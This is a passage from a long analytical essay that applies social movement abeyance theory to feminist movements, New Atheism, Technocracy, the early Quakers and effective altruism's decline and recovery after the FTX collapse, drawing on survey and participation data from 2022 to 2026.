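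Laurel Holland and Sherry Cable thought Taylor had paid too much attention to conditions outside the movement. Their *Reconceptualizing Social Movement Abeyance* (2002) is about Solutions to Issues of Concern to Knoxvillians, or SICK, a citizens' group that went through two cycles of abeyance and resurgence. They concluded, in a passage Kaftan quotes, that the group's ability to mobilize depended on "internal organizational factors rather than external political conditions".

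Holland (2004) tells the group's history in more detail in *Movement Professionalization*. She took part in the group from 1996 to 1999, sat on its board, interviewed 42 members and read its minutes and newsletters. The group formed in 1982 to oppose a $4 million cut in local health care for people who couldn't pay, and about 150 people joined the campaign. When one hospital refused to take part in a new plan, members delivered a letter threatening to hold their community meeting there. The next day's front page reported that the plan had gone through. The group moved on to other issues, such as telephone rates and the closure of fire halls, and in 1984 it used its first grant to hire an organizer. By the end of 1986 it had a budget of over $50,000 and three more staff.

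The first decline began when the organizer resigned. The replacements didn't stay, and the founder remembered one as very disruptive. For almost a year from late 1989, the group had no paid staff, and its budget fell below $9,000. A few volunteers, mostly Black women with long experience of activism, kept the group going but didn't have the resources for a new campaign.

In 1991 they hired a director who knew how to write grant applications. The budget rose above $43,000, and the chairperson wrote in the newsletter, "I know that you think SICK is dead", then assured members that it wasn't. The director also pushed a new issue, access to obstetricians and gynecologists for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Members telephoned 57 of these doctors in the area and found only two who were taking new patients and would accept Medicaid. The next year, 16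 organizations co-sponsored a public forum where a state legislator and the university hospital promised to act.

The second decline came in 1995, when the prenatal campaign ended and the director left. This time the older members knew what to do, and they had a new director by the end of the year. A campaign over Tennessee's welfare reform then attracted younger members.

The timing fits Holland and Cable's conclusion, since both declines began with a departure and ended after a hire. It also adds to Taylor's list of characteristics. The volunteers of 1990 had long service and strong commitment, which were enough to keep the group alive, but to revive it they needed someone who could raise money and run a campaign. The long-time members chose the staff carefully, and membership grew after each hire. Some sociologists would have expected paid staff to do harm. Frances Fox Piven and Richard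 Cloward, for example, argued that poor people's movements win through mass defiance and that formal organization tends to end it.

Even so, the case can't show that outside conditions are unimportant, because conditions in Knoxville were fairly good. The chairman of the county commission's finance committee told members that they were better organized than the commission. Taylor's definition requires a hostile environment, so she might not call this abeyance. Holland also counts the resolution of a major campaign as a sign of decline, so a victory can look like the beginning of abeyance. The recoveries also depended partly on outsiders. Foundations supplied most of the money, and the welfare issue arose from a law that Congress passed in 1996.

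### Networks without an organization

The National Woman's Party and the Knoxville group both had an office and a list of members. British feminism relied much more on informal networks, and in *Contemporary British Feminism* (2002) Paul Bagguley asked whether Taylor's theory could apply to it. He criticized her "rather narrow focus on formal social movement organizations", though he thought some formal organizations were better than networks at carrying a movement through abeyance. A movement made up mainly of networks risks "going beyond abeyance, and ceasing to exist", in words Kaftan quotes.

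An organization can pay someone to answer letters and apply for grants when hardly anyone else is interested, but a network lasts only as long as people stay in touch. Since nobody has the job of closing a network down, it may be gone for years before anyone notices.

But networks can be more durable than this suggests. Staggenborg (1998), in *Social movement communities and cycles of protest*, studied the women's movement in Bloomington, Indiana, and argued that a local community can sustain activists long after a wave of protest has ended. By "community" she means everyone who shares and advances the movement's goals, including people who belong to no political organization, along with feminist health clinics and women's music festivals. A community with weak ties between groups will struggle to run a long campaign but can still act in occasional bursts. During the Gulf War of 1990 and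 1991, for instance, younger peace activists joined veterans of the Vietnam War protests.

Staggenborg also expects the kind of commitment people have to affect whether they stay active. Some people join a movement because it threatens or helps a community they already belong to, such as a neighborhood or a church, and they tend to return to ordinary life when the crisis ends. Others act out of personal conviction and are likely to continue after their organization folds, though they may move to a different movement, as many feminists did when they joined the peace movement in the 1980s. A community of activists can also slowly turn into a subculture that has little to do with its original goals.

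Later events in Britain don't settle the disagreement. Dean (2012) lists Bagguley among several writers with a "gloomy" view of British feminism and argues that such views persisted despite evidence that it was reviving. But Bagguley could still have been right that the older networks died out, because younger women may have started again with little help from them. To rule this out, someone would have to trace contacts between the two generations.

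Effective altruism has both kinds of structure. Its foundations and charities have paid staff, while many of its local and student groups rely on volunteers and friendship. If Bagguley is right, the volunteer groups should be the first to disappear and the hardest to bring back.

### Two periods of abeyance in Turkey

Kaftan applied Taylor's theory to Turkey by reexamining existing histories of the women's movement there since 1923. The first period of abeyance, from 1935 to about 1960, began much as the American one had. Turkish women won full voting rights in 1934. The next year the Turkish Women's Union hosted an international feminist congress, which issued a declaration against Nazism, and then the Union dissolved. Historians disagree about why. Some say the government, which wanted to stay neutral, was displeased and closed it. Others say its members voted to dissolve because they had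 achieved their goal. Many of them moved into the ruling party's charities. The Second World War brought conscription and an economic crisis, and afterwards the struggle between the old ruling party and a new rival dominated politics.

The second period began after 2010 and had other causes. The religious and conservative Justice and Development Party was winning a larger share of the vote at each election, and Kaftan thinks it realized that it could safely be more repressive. Women's groups then struggled to find allies in parliament. Kaftan also blames a change in how the groups organize. Some exist only on social media and have no leader who could negotiate. Bagguley had a similar worry about networks.

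The two periods had such different causes that what ended the first is a poor guide to what might end the second. Even which party governs isn't a reliable guide. The Justice and Development Party had been in power since 2002, and one of the Turkish movement's major achievements, the penal code reforms of 2004, came early in the party's rule.

After the 1980 coup, the generals banned every organization in the country, including women's groups, yet feminism grew. An observer in 1980 who judged only by how open the political system was would have expected it to decline. Women had previously organized mostly inside left-wing groups run by men, and according to research Kaftan cites, the imprisonment of many of those men gave feminists an opportunity. In 1987, after a judge refused a divorce to a pregnant woman whose husband regularly beat her, about 3,000 women marched in Istanbul.

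Kaftan's use of "abeyance" is open to question, though. Kaftan names no group that kept the movement's goals alive during the first period, from 1935 to 1960. The women's associations of those years were mostly charitable or professional and tended to promote good motherhood. On this evidence, the movement may have ended and a new one begun. In the second period, Kaftan says, many groups are active, but she calls the movement dormant because they achieve so little. It is confusing to use the same word for a movement that has lost its organizations and one whose organizations achieve little.

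### Whether a quiet movement is in abeyance

American researchers have disagreed in much the same way, and Taylor has been associated with both sides. Staggenborg and Taylor (2005), in *Whatever Happened to The Women's Movement?*, argued that the movement "continues to thrive". They cited the growth of women's organizations, including their spread abroad, and the feminists working inside institutions and other movements. They also thought the movement was still capable of open confrontation.

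Eight years later Alison Crossley, whose doctoral research Taylor supervised, argued that American feminism was in abeyance. *Social Movement Continuity and Abeyance* (Crossley 2013) compared Smith College, the University of Minnesota and the University of California, Santa Barbara, using 75 interviews and a survey of 1,400 students. Crossley found feminism where few people would look for it, such as in multicultural sororities and student government. Feminist students were also active in antiracist and queer groups and in protests against higher fees, and much of their activity had moved online.

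The two studies present similar evidence and differ only in how they label it. Staggenborg and Taylor were answering people who judged a movement by its public protests, so they emphasized everything else it did. Crossley started from the lack of wider support and treated the same sort of activity as a way to survive without it. Epstein gives a third description in *Feminist Consciousness After the Women's Movement*, which could be true alongside the other two. She agrees that there are many organizations but says there is no longer an organized movement that engages millions of women.

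Crossley's work changes the theory in one respect. The National Woman's Party survived by keeping to itself, with members who stayed for decades. Students leave after about four years, and the feminists among them spread into other movements. If the campuses kept feminism going, they must have done so without the exclusiveness or temporality that Taylor described, and the university presumably provided the continuity.

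The answer also depends on how researchers count activity. Anne Costain tracked the American women's movement through the *New York Times Index*, and Bagguley used *The Times* of London. Newspaper records favor movements that hold marches. The ANU project cites a comparison of five movements in West Germany in which the women's movement had the lowest proportion of protest events, although the country had many women's groups. In *Premature Obituaries*, Sawer (2010) thinks this helps explain why writers in so many countries have wrongly declared the women's movement dead. Protest databases leave out work inside institutions, and many scholars have assumed that such work begins only when a movement is over.

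*Movement Institutions* (Bereni and Revillard, 2018) argues that French government agencies for women's rights can do more than shelter a few sympathetic officials and can make protest part of their routine. Public attention is also a poor guide to a movement's later influence. The New Republic's *The Forgotten Feminists of the Backlash Decade* reviews a history by Lisa Levenstein, who says that feminism became almost invisible to the public in the 1990s while activists developed methods that later organizers used in the Women's March and #MeToo.

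Researchers can also define movement activity too broadly. If a festival, a friendship and a government job all count, hardly any movement will ever seem to have ended. Membership figures can mislead too. The Knoxville group's mailing list fell from 800 names to 80 when its new director removed people who had been inactive for years. The old list had overstated the group's active membership, and the drop didn't reflect a sudden loss of activists. Press coverage would be an especially bad measure of activity in effective altruism, because the FTX fraud itself generated so much of it.

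### What this means for forecasts

None of these researchers offers a way to tell how long abeyance will last. Kaftan says that "we cannot predict when the present abeyance period will end" and suggests only that a change in the government's thinking or in cultural norms could end it. That is nearly circular, since the hostility of government and culture is what defines the period. The cases so far vary enormously in length.

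| Case | Decline began | Revival | What came shortly before the revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| American women's movement | 1920 or 1945 | Mid-1960s | The Civil Rights Act |
| Turkish women's movement, first period | 1935 | 1960s | A coup and a new constitution |
| Knoxville group, first decline | About 1987 | 1991 | A new director |
| Knoxville group, second decline | 1995 | 1996 to 1997 | A new director and a federal welfare law |
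| Single-payer campaign | 2010 | By 2017 | Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign |
| Turkish women's movement, second period | After 2010 | None by 2020 | |

Many of these dates are debatable. Independent feminism in Turkey didn't gain much strength until the 1980s, which would make the first gap there almost twice as long. Such periods are even harder to judge as they happen. Meyer (2021), in *Movement Analysis on the Fly*, uses the first Women's March to argue that social scientists often misjudge current movements because they study a short period and a few variables, while the causes and effects of protest are spread much more widely. In 2014, for example, most leaders of the single-payer campaign thought it had lost energy, but by December 2017 McDonough (2017) was writing about "new grassroots ferment" for the same policy. In their interviews, the leaders had given no hint of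 when the revival would come or that a presidential candidate would play such a large part in it.

A conditional forecast is more realistic. It should cover one issue and one government at a time, because a movement may be able to win on one law while it has no chance on another. It should also identify who would use a political opening. The Knoxville volunteers couldn't have run the prenatal campaign in 1990, however receptive the county was, but they could a year later because they had hired someone. It is easier to find out whether a group has money in reserve and people who can run a campaign than to predict when the political climate will change.

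Waiting also hurts some movements more than others. American feminists lost policies in the 1980s that they could still hope to win later. AI safety advocates want to prevent harms that some of them expect within a few years, and some of those harms would be irreversible. Taylor's theory would count a core that survived for forty years and then helped start a revival as a success, but for AI safety, a revival after that long could easily come too late.

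## New Atheism, Technocracy and the early Quakers after scandal

Nearly every movement in the abeyance literature came back, partly because of how researchers find their cases. Historians trace successful movements back to their predecessors, and few people write about small groups that led to nothing. The definition of abeyance adds to this bias, because if a movement never mobilizes again, researchers conclude in hindsight that it was dying rather than in abeyance.

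Suppose ten movements each keep a core through a bad decade, and two later revive while eight fade. Researchers who study only the two will find a surviving core behind every revival and may conclude that keeping a core leads to revival, though it did so in only two of ten cases. They may also notice that both cores were centralized and exclusive, and credit the revivals to those features without learning that the eight failures had them too.

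Two in ten might still be a good record, depending on what happened to similar movements that lost their cores. A core is worth having if none of those revived, but it made no difference if two in ten of them also revived because new people took up the cause without help from veterans. Abeyance research has little to offer on either group. The exceptions include White and Finnegan, who studied the single-payer campaign before anyone knew it would revive, and Kaftan, who wrote before her second Turkish period had ended. On the whole, the theory explains how a core survives better than it predicts whether that survival will lead to anything.

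### A list of movements that had scandals

A 2025 post on the EA Forum chose cases differently. It treated EA as declining and looked for earlier movements in the same position, whatever became of them. To qualify, a movement had to begin among an intellectual elite, gain influence by persuasion instead of seeking power, suffer a damaging and partly self-inflicted scandal, and then decline. Five qualified: New Atheism, the Saint-Simonians (French utopian socialists of the early nineteenth century), Technocracy, Moral Re-Armament (a Christian revival movement that recruited at elite universities) and the early Quakers. Only the Quakers recovered, and the post concluded that EA was unlikely to regain its former influence.

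The method includes only movements that declined, which excludes any that had a scandal and carried on, so the list probably makes survival look rarer than it is. The author, who says they are not a historian, relied on memory, web searches and suggestions from a language model. They assume that EA is in decline without arguing for it. When a commenter objected, they replied that the post was about what to expect if EA is declining, which leaves open whether it is.

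### New Atheism

New Atheism took off with bestsellers by Sam Harris, Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett and Christopher Hitchens between 2004 and 2007. They attacked religion when the September 11 attacks and the religious right's alliance with George W. Bush had made it seem an urgent political problem. In *New Atheism* (2019), a Slate Star Codex essay that the Forum post recommends, Scott Alexander doubts that a teenager at the time would believe how much people once argued about atheism online.

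In 2011 the blogger Rebecca Watson posted a video about a man who had propositioned her in an elevator at four in the morning during an atheist conference in Ireland. She received a great deal of misogynistic abuse, and Dawkins said she should grow a thicker skin. The next year another blogger, Jen McCreight, launched Atheism Plus, which linked atheism to campaigns against racism, sexism and homophobia. Opponents called it a left-wing takeover and insisted that atheism meant only not believing in gods.

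The Forum post dates the movement's decline from 2011 or 2012, which is probably too early. According to *Whatever happened to new atheism?* (2025), an article in *Politics and Religion*, online searches for the subject stayed high until early 2014. The Secular Student Alliance grew from 129 campus groups in August 2009 to 328 in May 2012, and tens of thousands of people attended a Reason Rally in Washington that year. The movement's failure was more obvious by 2016, when few people came to a second rally.

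According to the article, "atheism" had united people because each could decide what else it stood for. As the movement grew, they discovered how much they disagreed, and the polarization of American politics after 2008 made compromise impossible. On this account, the harassment dispute exposed an existing division. The Forum post also lists Hitchens's death in 2011 among the movement's misfortunes, but Freethought Blogs' *Atheist movement postmortems* (2019) points out that he died before the decline began, and argues that journalists exaggerate how much the celebrities mattered.

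A core of the movement survived in American Atheists and the Freedom From Religion Foundation, which are older than New Atheism and outlasted it. They kept up some of its networks and its campaign for equal treatment, but they could not preserve its collective identity. By 2015 the activist Greta Christina thought there were increasingly "two atheist movements". Many on the left put their energy into social justice campaigns, while some on the right came to see religious conservatives as allies against "woke" activists.

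Meanwhile, the problem had come to seem less urgent. According to the Forum post, religion stopped being the main dividing line in American politics during Barack Obama's presidency. The share of Americans with no religious affiliation rose from 16 percent in 2007 to 32 percent in 2022, and the share willing to vote for an atheist president rose from 54 percent in 2012 to 60 percent by the end of the decade. In *Once again, the superstitionists proclaim the death of New Atheism* (2026), published on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne cites the growing number of unaffiliated Americans against those who say the movement failed. But a movement can collapse while its cause advances, and these figures don't show that New Atheists contributed much to the change.

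The loss of an opponent can't fully explain New Atheism's decline. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, as religious conservatives had wanted for decades. Religious influence on reproductive health care had been one of the atheist movement's original grievances, yet the ruling did not revive the movement. By then its former members no longer agreed on who their opponents were.

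### Technocracy

Technocracy became popular during the Great Depression. Its leader, Howard Scott, presented himself as an engineer, though much of his past was impossible to verify. Scott argued that machines were eliminating jobs faster than new industries could create them, and that the "Price System", meaning any economy based on money, would therefore collapse. Engineers would then run North America and give everyone an equal allowance of energy certificates. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, technocracy clubs may have had as many as 250,000 members in early 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed.

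On January 13, 1933, Scott gave a rambling speech on national radio, full of figures he couldn't support. Engineers at Columbia University who had worked with him broke away, the American Engineering Council called technocracy a hoax, and the press turned hostile. The movement split into Scott's organization, Technocracy Inc., and a reformist group that the New Deal eventually absorbed.

Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, attributes the movement's rapid decline to its failure to reconcile rule by engineers with democracy. The Forum post's date for the end of the movement's greatest influence, the mid-1930s, is right for public interest, but Scott's organization was still growing then. Adair (1970), in *The Technocrats 1919-1967*, a master's thesis that draws on a year of taking part in the Vancouver section, found that the movement was strongest in 1938–40 and 1945–47.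 In 1946 the Vancouver Technocrats held 221 public meetings with a total attendance of 17,326 and received 676 membership applications. The following year 5,000 people there paid a dollar each to hear Scott speak.

Technocracy therefore recovered from its scandal, at least as an organization, but not from being wrong about the economy. Scott had predicted that the Price System would collapse by 1937, and then before 1940. The war and the prosperity that followed made a collapse look remote. In 1948 the members who wanted a more active program broke away, and the rest continued to wait for the collapse.

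In 1960 a Technocracy magazine promised that when opportunity knocked again, the organization would be "at the doors, ready and waiting". By the late 1960s its Vancouver section had 15 to 20 active members and met in a former funeral parlor. Most participants had belonged for at least twenty years. About 20 people attended the monthly public lecture, usually no more than three or four of them outsiders, but the speaker still addressed the audience as if everyone were new. Adair watched one eager recruit struggle to find a member who would look for the application forms.

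Technocracy Inc. had all five characteristics of an abeyance structure. Its members stayed for decades, remained committed, and believed that only a small elite could understand their ideas. Headquarters approved every speaker and article. The organization had its own culture, with gray uniforms, a salute and a study course. As Taylor's theory predicts, it outlived nearly every other Depression-era movement, and it still runs a website. It also preserved its goals and a strong collective identity. But its members stopped using most of their tactics, and those in Vancouver knew little about the sections elsewhere. Technocracy belongs with the eight movements in the invented example that kept a core and never revived.

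Like the Technocrats, the National Woman's Party in the 1950s was small, aging and convinced that it was right. The main difference is that the civil rights movement later put a bill before Congress that the party could try to amend, while the economy that the Technocrats expected to collapse kept growing. An organization that survives still needs events to bring its cause back.

The Technocrats also made poor use of their one opportunity. When automation became a public concern in the 1950s, much as Scott had predicted, they announced that events had proved them right and reprinted their old articles, but the organization kept shrinking. They had little to offer anyone who wanted to do something about automation, because they held that no solution was possible without replacing the whole economy. The National Woman's Party, by contrast, had kept up its contacts in Congress and wanted something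 that legislators could grant in a single vote.

One of Technocracy's ideas did better outside the organization. The geologist M. King Hubbert, who had founded Technocracy Inc. with Scott, joined Shell and continued to study the limits of energy supplies. In 1956 he published the theory of oil production now known as Hubbert's peak.

The Forum post suggested that Technocracy's failed predictions might be a warning for AI safety if advanced AI had not arrived by the mid-2030s. AI has progressed so quickly since then that this danger now looks much smaller. It is more likely that events will make AI safety urgent before its advocates have the people and plans to respond.

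### The early Quakers

The Quakers became an organized movement in 1652, when the preacher George Fox found a base at Swarthmoor Hall in the north of England. Margaret Fell, who lived there, paid for much of the early missionary work and helped Fox direct it. Many Quakers considered another preacher, James Nayler, Fox's equal. In late 1656 Nayler rode into Bristol in apparent imitation of Christ's entry into Jerusalem, and Parliament had him flogged, branded and imprisoned. Fox was in prison when the crisis began, and the movement was in disarray until his release.

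Clare Martin writes that the affair made the public and the government more hostile to Quakers. Persecution continued after the monarchy returned in 1660. In 1662 Parliament passed a law aimed specifically at Quakers. The authorities then imprisoned the two leading ministers in London, and both were dead by early 1663.

The Forum post credits the Quakers' recovery to stricter discipline and to Fox's willingness to give up some control. Historians and Quakers disagree about how far Nayler prompted this discipline. Quaker Faith & Practice's *Openings*, British Quakers' own account, traces it to the need to support members who were suffering and to limit individual behavior. Masters, in *Why do we blame the victim?*, disputes the received view that Nayler's conduct forced the change. The dates partly support Masters. Quakers had held regular regional meetings since 1653, and the best-known disciplinary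 document, the "Testimony of the Brethren", dates from 1666. It followed a different dispute, over whether men should remove their hats to pray, although many of the dissidents had been Nayler's supporters.

Persecution gave the Quakers practical reasons to organize. From 1657 Fox had county meetings send money to London, along with reports of imprisonments and other penalties. After leaving prison again in 1666, he spent much of the next two years traveling to set up local monthly meetings. From 1673 a committee of ministers checked publications before they went to press, and from 1676 the Meeting for Sufferings organized legal help and lobbied the king and Parliament.

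Fox shared the leadership with others but gave them a strong central organization, in which about a dozen Londoners did most of the national work. The Forum post's claim that he decentralized the movement is therefore misleading. When Fox died in 1691, the movement's business carried on almost without interruption.

The Quakers' core clearly survived and performed all three functions. Local meetings kept members in touch, the London bodies became skilled at lobbying and legal defense, and common rules made it clearer who was a Quaker. The rules also led some members to leave, in a dispute that began over women's meetings and their part in approving marriages.

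The Quakers' problem also stayed urgent. They needed protection from the law at least until the Toleration Act of 1689, and their religious message didn't depend on a particular event. Martin cites Stephen Trowell's argument that when Christ's physical return no longer seemed imminent, leading Quakers began to describe the second coming as spiritual and internal. The Technocrats were also waiting for a new age, but they could only postpone it.

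The Forum post concedes that the Quakers fit its criteria worst. They were not clearly an elite movement, the Nayler affair is only arguably comparable to FTX, and some of their troubles came from the state. It is also doubtful that they declined. The post gives no figures for a fall in membership and puts the number of Quakers in the tens of thousands by the 1660s, after the scandal. If the movement was growing throughout, it withstood the scandal rather than recovering from a decline, and the list contains no recoveries. The only movement on the list to do well would then also be one that the post's own criteria should have excluded.

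## The effective altruism community from 2022 to 2026

EA was declining in 2023 and 2024, when most measures of participation fell or stopped rising. The community was probably growing again by 2025, when the Forum post behind these comparisons appeared, but the post assumed that EA was declining.

### What fell after the bankruptcy

In October 2023, another post on the EA Forum compiled the participation figures that EA organizations publish. Most of the longer series had changed direction around November 2022.

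| Measure | Before the collapse | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| EA newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month | Down 153 a month |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | More than a year earlier in every month since 2017 | 10 to 20% fewer than in 2022 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | Not given | About 70% fewer than in 2022 |
| Logged-in Forum users | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | No change in the year to August |

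The most dramatic figure, the fall in pledges, means that far fewer people were joining Giving What We Can, but the existing members may all have kept giving. The newsletter lost about 1,400 subscribers in nine months, perhaps 2 or 3 percent of its list, judging by the roughly 64,000 it had in January 2026. The drop at EA Funds, which pools donations and distributes them as grants, is better evidence of lost activity. In September 2023, EA Funds had fewer donors than in any month since November 2020.

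Trust within the community also fell. The research organization Rethink Priorities added questions about FTX to its annual survey of the EA community in December 2022, and 1,312 people answered them. *FTX community response survey results* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports that 31 percent had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures, and that 38 percent were less likely to associate with EA. More than half had new concerns about the organizations that run the community, but only 25 percent had new concerns about EA's principles. Members who prioritized long-term risks such as AI, the group most likely to support AI safety work, were less concerned on every question than those who prioritized global poverty or mental health.

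*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10 around the end of 2023, down from 6.99 just after the FTX collapse. Yet respondents to the later survey remembered being even less satisfied in the aftermath of the collapse than they were when surveyed. Satisfaction may therefore have been lowest during 2023, as members learned more about the fraud and other scandals followed, including one over how the community had handled a prominent member's sexual misconduct.

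In the same survey, 39 percent said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29 percent more engaged. Only 4.3 percent had stopped working on EA projects, and 2.5 percent had stopped donating. The last two figures are almost certainly too low for the community as a whole, because people who leave a movement rarely fill in its surveys.

### What barely moved

80,000 Hours, the careers service, held up much better than the rest. Its website visits, newsletter sign-ups and applications for advice dipped in the first half of 2023, but its figures overall showed no large effect from FTX. Attendance at the main EA conference in London rose that year, though organizers choose whom to admit and could have filled the places even if fewer people had applied.

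The general public hardly noticed EA's connection to FTX. When Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans in early 2023, few had heard of EA, and about 99 percent of those who had did not mention FTX. At universities, only 13 of the 233 students who had come across EA brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. These surveys may understate the damage. One commenter pointed out that students had been asked what EA meant and where they had heard of it, which wouldn't necessarily draw out a bad opinion. Others wanted to know about the groups EA recruits from, such as machine learning researchers and the San Francisco technology industry, but nobody had published figures for those.

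This pattern fits poorly with the abeyance explanation, which depends on hostility from outside. Press coverage of EA was hostile after FTX, but the best-documented loss of trust was among EA's own members, who trusted their leaders less. In that respect, EA in 2023 resembled the Knoxville citizens' group, whose troubles began inside the organization.

### The dispute over causes

The Forum analysis deliberately left open why participation had fallen. It listed several possible causes, such as disillusionment with EA's leaders or principles and a shortage of money, including money for outreach. In a newsletter's figures, for example, disillusionment might show up as more people unsubscribing, and a cut in advertising as fewer new subscribers. The public figures show only the net change, so they cannot distinguish between these causes.

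The timing of the fall in donations points to disillusionment rather than cuts to outreach. EA Funds normally has 36 percent more donors in December than in November because of year-end giving, but in December 2022 it had only 6 percent more. FTX had gone bankrupt just a few weeks earlier, so cuts to outreach would hardly have had time to take effect. The December survey suggests members were disillusioned mainly with leaders and organizations, since most still accepted the principles of effective altruism.

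The experience of 80,000 Hours suggests that outreach also mattered. It advertised and had the equivalent of three full-time staff working on outreach, which it believed was the largest such team at any EA organization. Its figures did not fall as far as everyone else's, as they should have if people had been avoiding EA ideas altogether. The effects of outreach and money are difficult to separate, because the organizations that lost FTX grants had less to spend on conferences, travel and recruitment. The EAGx conference in Berlin, for example, had a smaller budget in 2023 and had to admit fewer people.

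A member of staff at 80,000 Hours questioned whether the slowdown needed much explanation. Many of the figures had only returned to their levels of 2021 or early 2022, which looked like "a return to a historically normal level of growth". The summer and autumn of 2022 had been unusual, because FTX money was available and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was heavily publicised. The analyst replied that fast growth normally slows gradually, but this growth had stopped at once, and the newsletter and EA Funds were shrinking. Another commenter said that even a flat 2023 was a poor result, because the public's sudden interest in the dangers of AI should have made it a very good year for EA.

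Disillusionment probably explains the first few months best. It is a weaker explanation for 2024, when the community's main organization was no longer trying to grow.

### Two years without recruiting

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Forum and the EA Global conferences, and supports local groups. After FTX collapsed, it looked for a new chief executive, and its board was open to candidates who wanted a different strategy. Zachary Robinson, who got the job, decided against closing the Centre, renaming it or turning it into an AI organization. Robinson and Howie explained in *Stewardship* (March 2025) that the Centre had "explicitly deprioritized trying to grow the EA community" during 2024 so that it could rebuild itself. It cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24 percent, and made more than 20 hires.

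Robinson and Howie wrote that EA had been in a "defensive crouch" for more than two years, and that nobody had made a concerted effort to expand it since the collapse. Even so, many of the Centre's programs had lost only a modest number of participants. They believed that EA was still larger in 2025 than in 2021, before FTX's money and fame had brought people in, though they described the data behind this as unfinished.

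The Centre's restraint makes it harder to judge how hostile the environment was. When an organization stops recruiting, participation usually falls even if the public is indifferent, because some people leave every year. Sawyers and Meyer described a similar retreat among American feminists in the 1980s, who withdrew from politics and may have missed opportunities as a result. EA's missed opportunity would have been in 2023, when a large new audience wanted to hear about AI risk and the Centre had other concerns. Robinson and Howie could fairly answer that a community with so little trust in its leaders was in no condition to recruit.

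### What grew in 2025

The new strategy aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10 percent in 2025, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's programs grew by 20 to 25 percent. The Centre's *CEA is growing again* presents this growth as a reversal of two years of moderate decline, and sorts people into tiers by how deeply they are involved.

| Who the tier counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People exploring EA, for instance by reading three pages of its website or clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
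| People who come back, for instance by finishing an online course or attending a regional EAGx conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| People starting to act on EA principles, mainly those who attend EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Recent users of the Centre's programs who now make significant contributions, mostly through their jobs | 2,250 | 2,700 |

Each tier includes everyone in the tiers above it, so the numbers can't be added together, and the tiers require very different levels of involvement. The Centre redesigned its website that year, and the number of visitors who read at least three pages rose from 31,000 to about 40,200. This increase probably accounts for most of the growth in the broadest tier. Reading three web pages isn't participation in the sense that paying dues to the National Woman's Party was. Attendance at EA Global is a better measure, and it rose from 2,294 people to 2,943.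 The 2025 London conference was the largest EA Global so far, with 1,596 attendees, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025).

The Centre reports 20 percent growth at EAGx conferences, but its attendance figures show a rise from 2,866 to 3,238, which is 13 percent. The 20 percent figure for the top tier is partly an estimate, because a data supplier's fault ended the count in November.

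Readers of the report on the Forum were pleased but wanted data from more years. One pointed out that growth of 25 percent would be less impressive if participation often moved by 10 or 20 percent in a year. The Centre's public dashboard would have helped, but it had not been updated regularly since early 2025. The published tiers start in 2024, so they can't show whether the community has regained its 2022 peak. That missing comparison matters more than the exact size of the increase, since growth after two years of decline may only be a return to earlier levels.

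Figures that don't depend on the tiers also rose. The newsletter's total grew through 2025 after falling in the two previous years. Giving What We Can, a separate organization, received more than a thousand new pledges in the year to early 2026, a rise of 24 percent. At EA Global in San Francisco early that year, 50 people pledged a tenth of their income in one day, more than had joined in Giving What We Can's first year.

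For 2026 the Centre set a lower target of 10 to 15 percent because it wanted to use the year to prepare for faster growth from 2027. No full-year figures exist yet. In November 2026 Robinson told the news agency AFP, "We're on an up right now," and pointed to attendance at EA Global in New York the previous month. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), which carries the interview, gives no attendance figure, so the claim is still only the opinion of someone whose job is to promote the movement.

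### Better conditions or more recruiting

If EA had been in abeyance, an improvement in its environment should have helped to end the abeyance. Some signs of improvement appeared before the new strategy could have had much effect. The university groups that the Centre supported closely all received more applications for their introductory courses in autumn 2024 than a year earlier. In February 2025, the EA Global conference near San Francisco was the largest in the United States since 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) also cites research from early 2025 in which most people familiar with EA viewed it favorably, as they had the year before, but claims no credit for this.

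But the growth was greatest where the Centre had expanded what it offered. It ran nine introductory events called EA Summits in 2025, up from three, and total attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. The Centre found new audiences by holding more events, while average attendance fell from about 135 to about 120. A general revival of interest in EA should also have increased activity on the Forum, where anyone can create an account at any time. But the number of users who logged in rose by only 1 percent, and the number who both read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell slightly, from 1,809 to 1,798.

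Effective Altruism Netherlands is an even clearer case. In 2025 it hired agencies to run its advertising and rebuilt its website. Applications for its introductory course rose from about 93 in all of 2024 to about 100 every quarter, and the number of people who finished the course rose from 36 to 87. By the middle of 2025 more than half of the applications came through Instagram, which had produced almost none at the beginning of 2024. The Dutch public's view of EA probably didn't change that much in a year.

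The Centre's spending rose by only 0.4 percent on a comparable basis in 2025, so more money doesn't explain its growth that year. Funding may matter more from 2026. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has roughly tripled its budget for groups that promote effective giving and high-impact careers, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026).

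Renewed recruiting therefore explains most of the measured growth, though it might well have failed in early 2023, when even many members didn't want to be associated with EA. Recruiting needed tolerable conditions, which apparently existed by 2024. The Centre could perhaps have started a year sooner. Like the Knoxville group after it hired a new director, EA grew again when people with a budget worked to expand it.

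### People who avoided the name

In the survey at the end of 2023, 31 percent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas and projects. This was the most common of the behavior changes the survey asked about. Another 15 percent had stopped promoting EA altogether temporarily, and 6 percent permanently. Moss later explained that most of the other changes, such as no longer attending events, were concentrated among dissatisfied members. Dropping the name was common among satisfied members too, which suggests many did it for tactical reasons.

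Some groups close to the National Woman's Party, such as the business and professional women's federation, likewise supported the Equal Rights Amendment but kept their distance from feminism. In EA, the Centre for Effective Altruism was in a position like the party's. It kept "effective altruism" in its name while others who shared the ideas were finding new ways to describe themselves.

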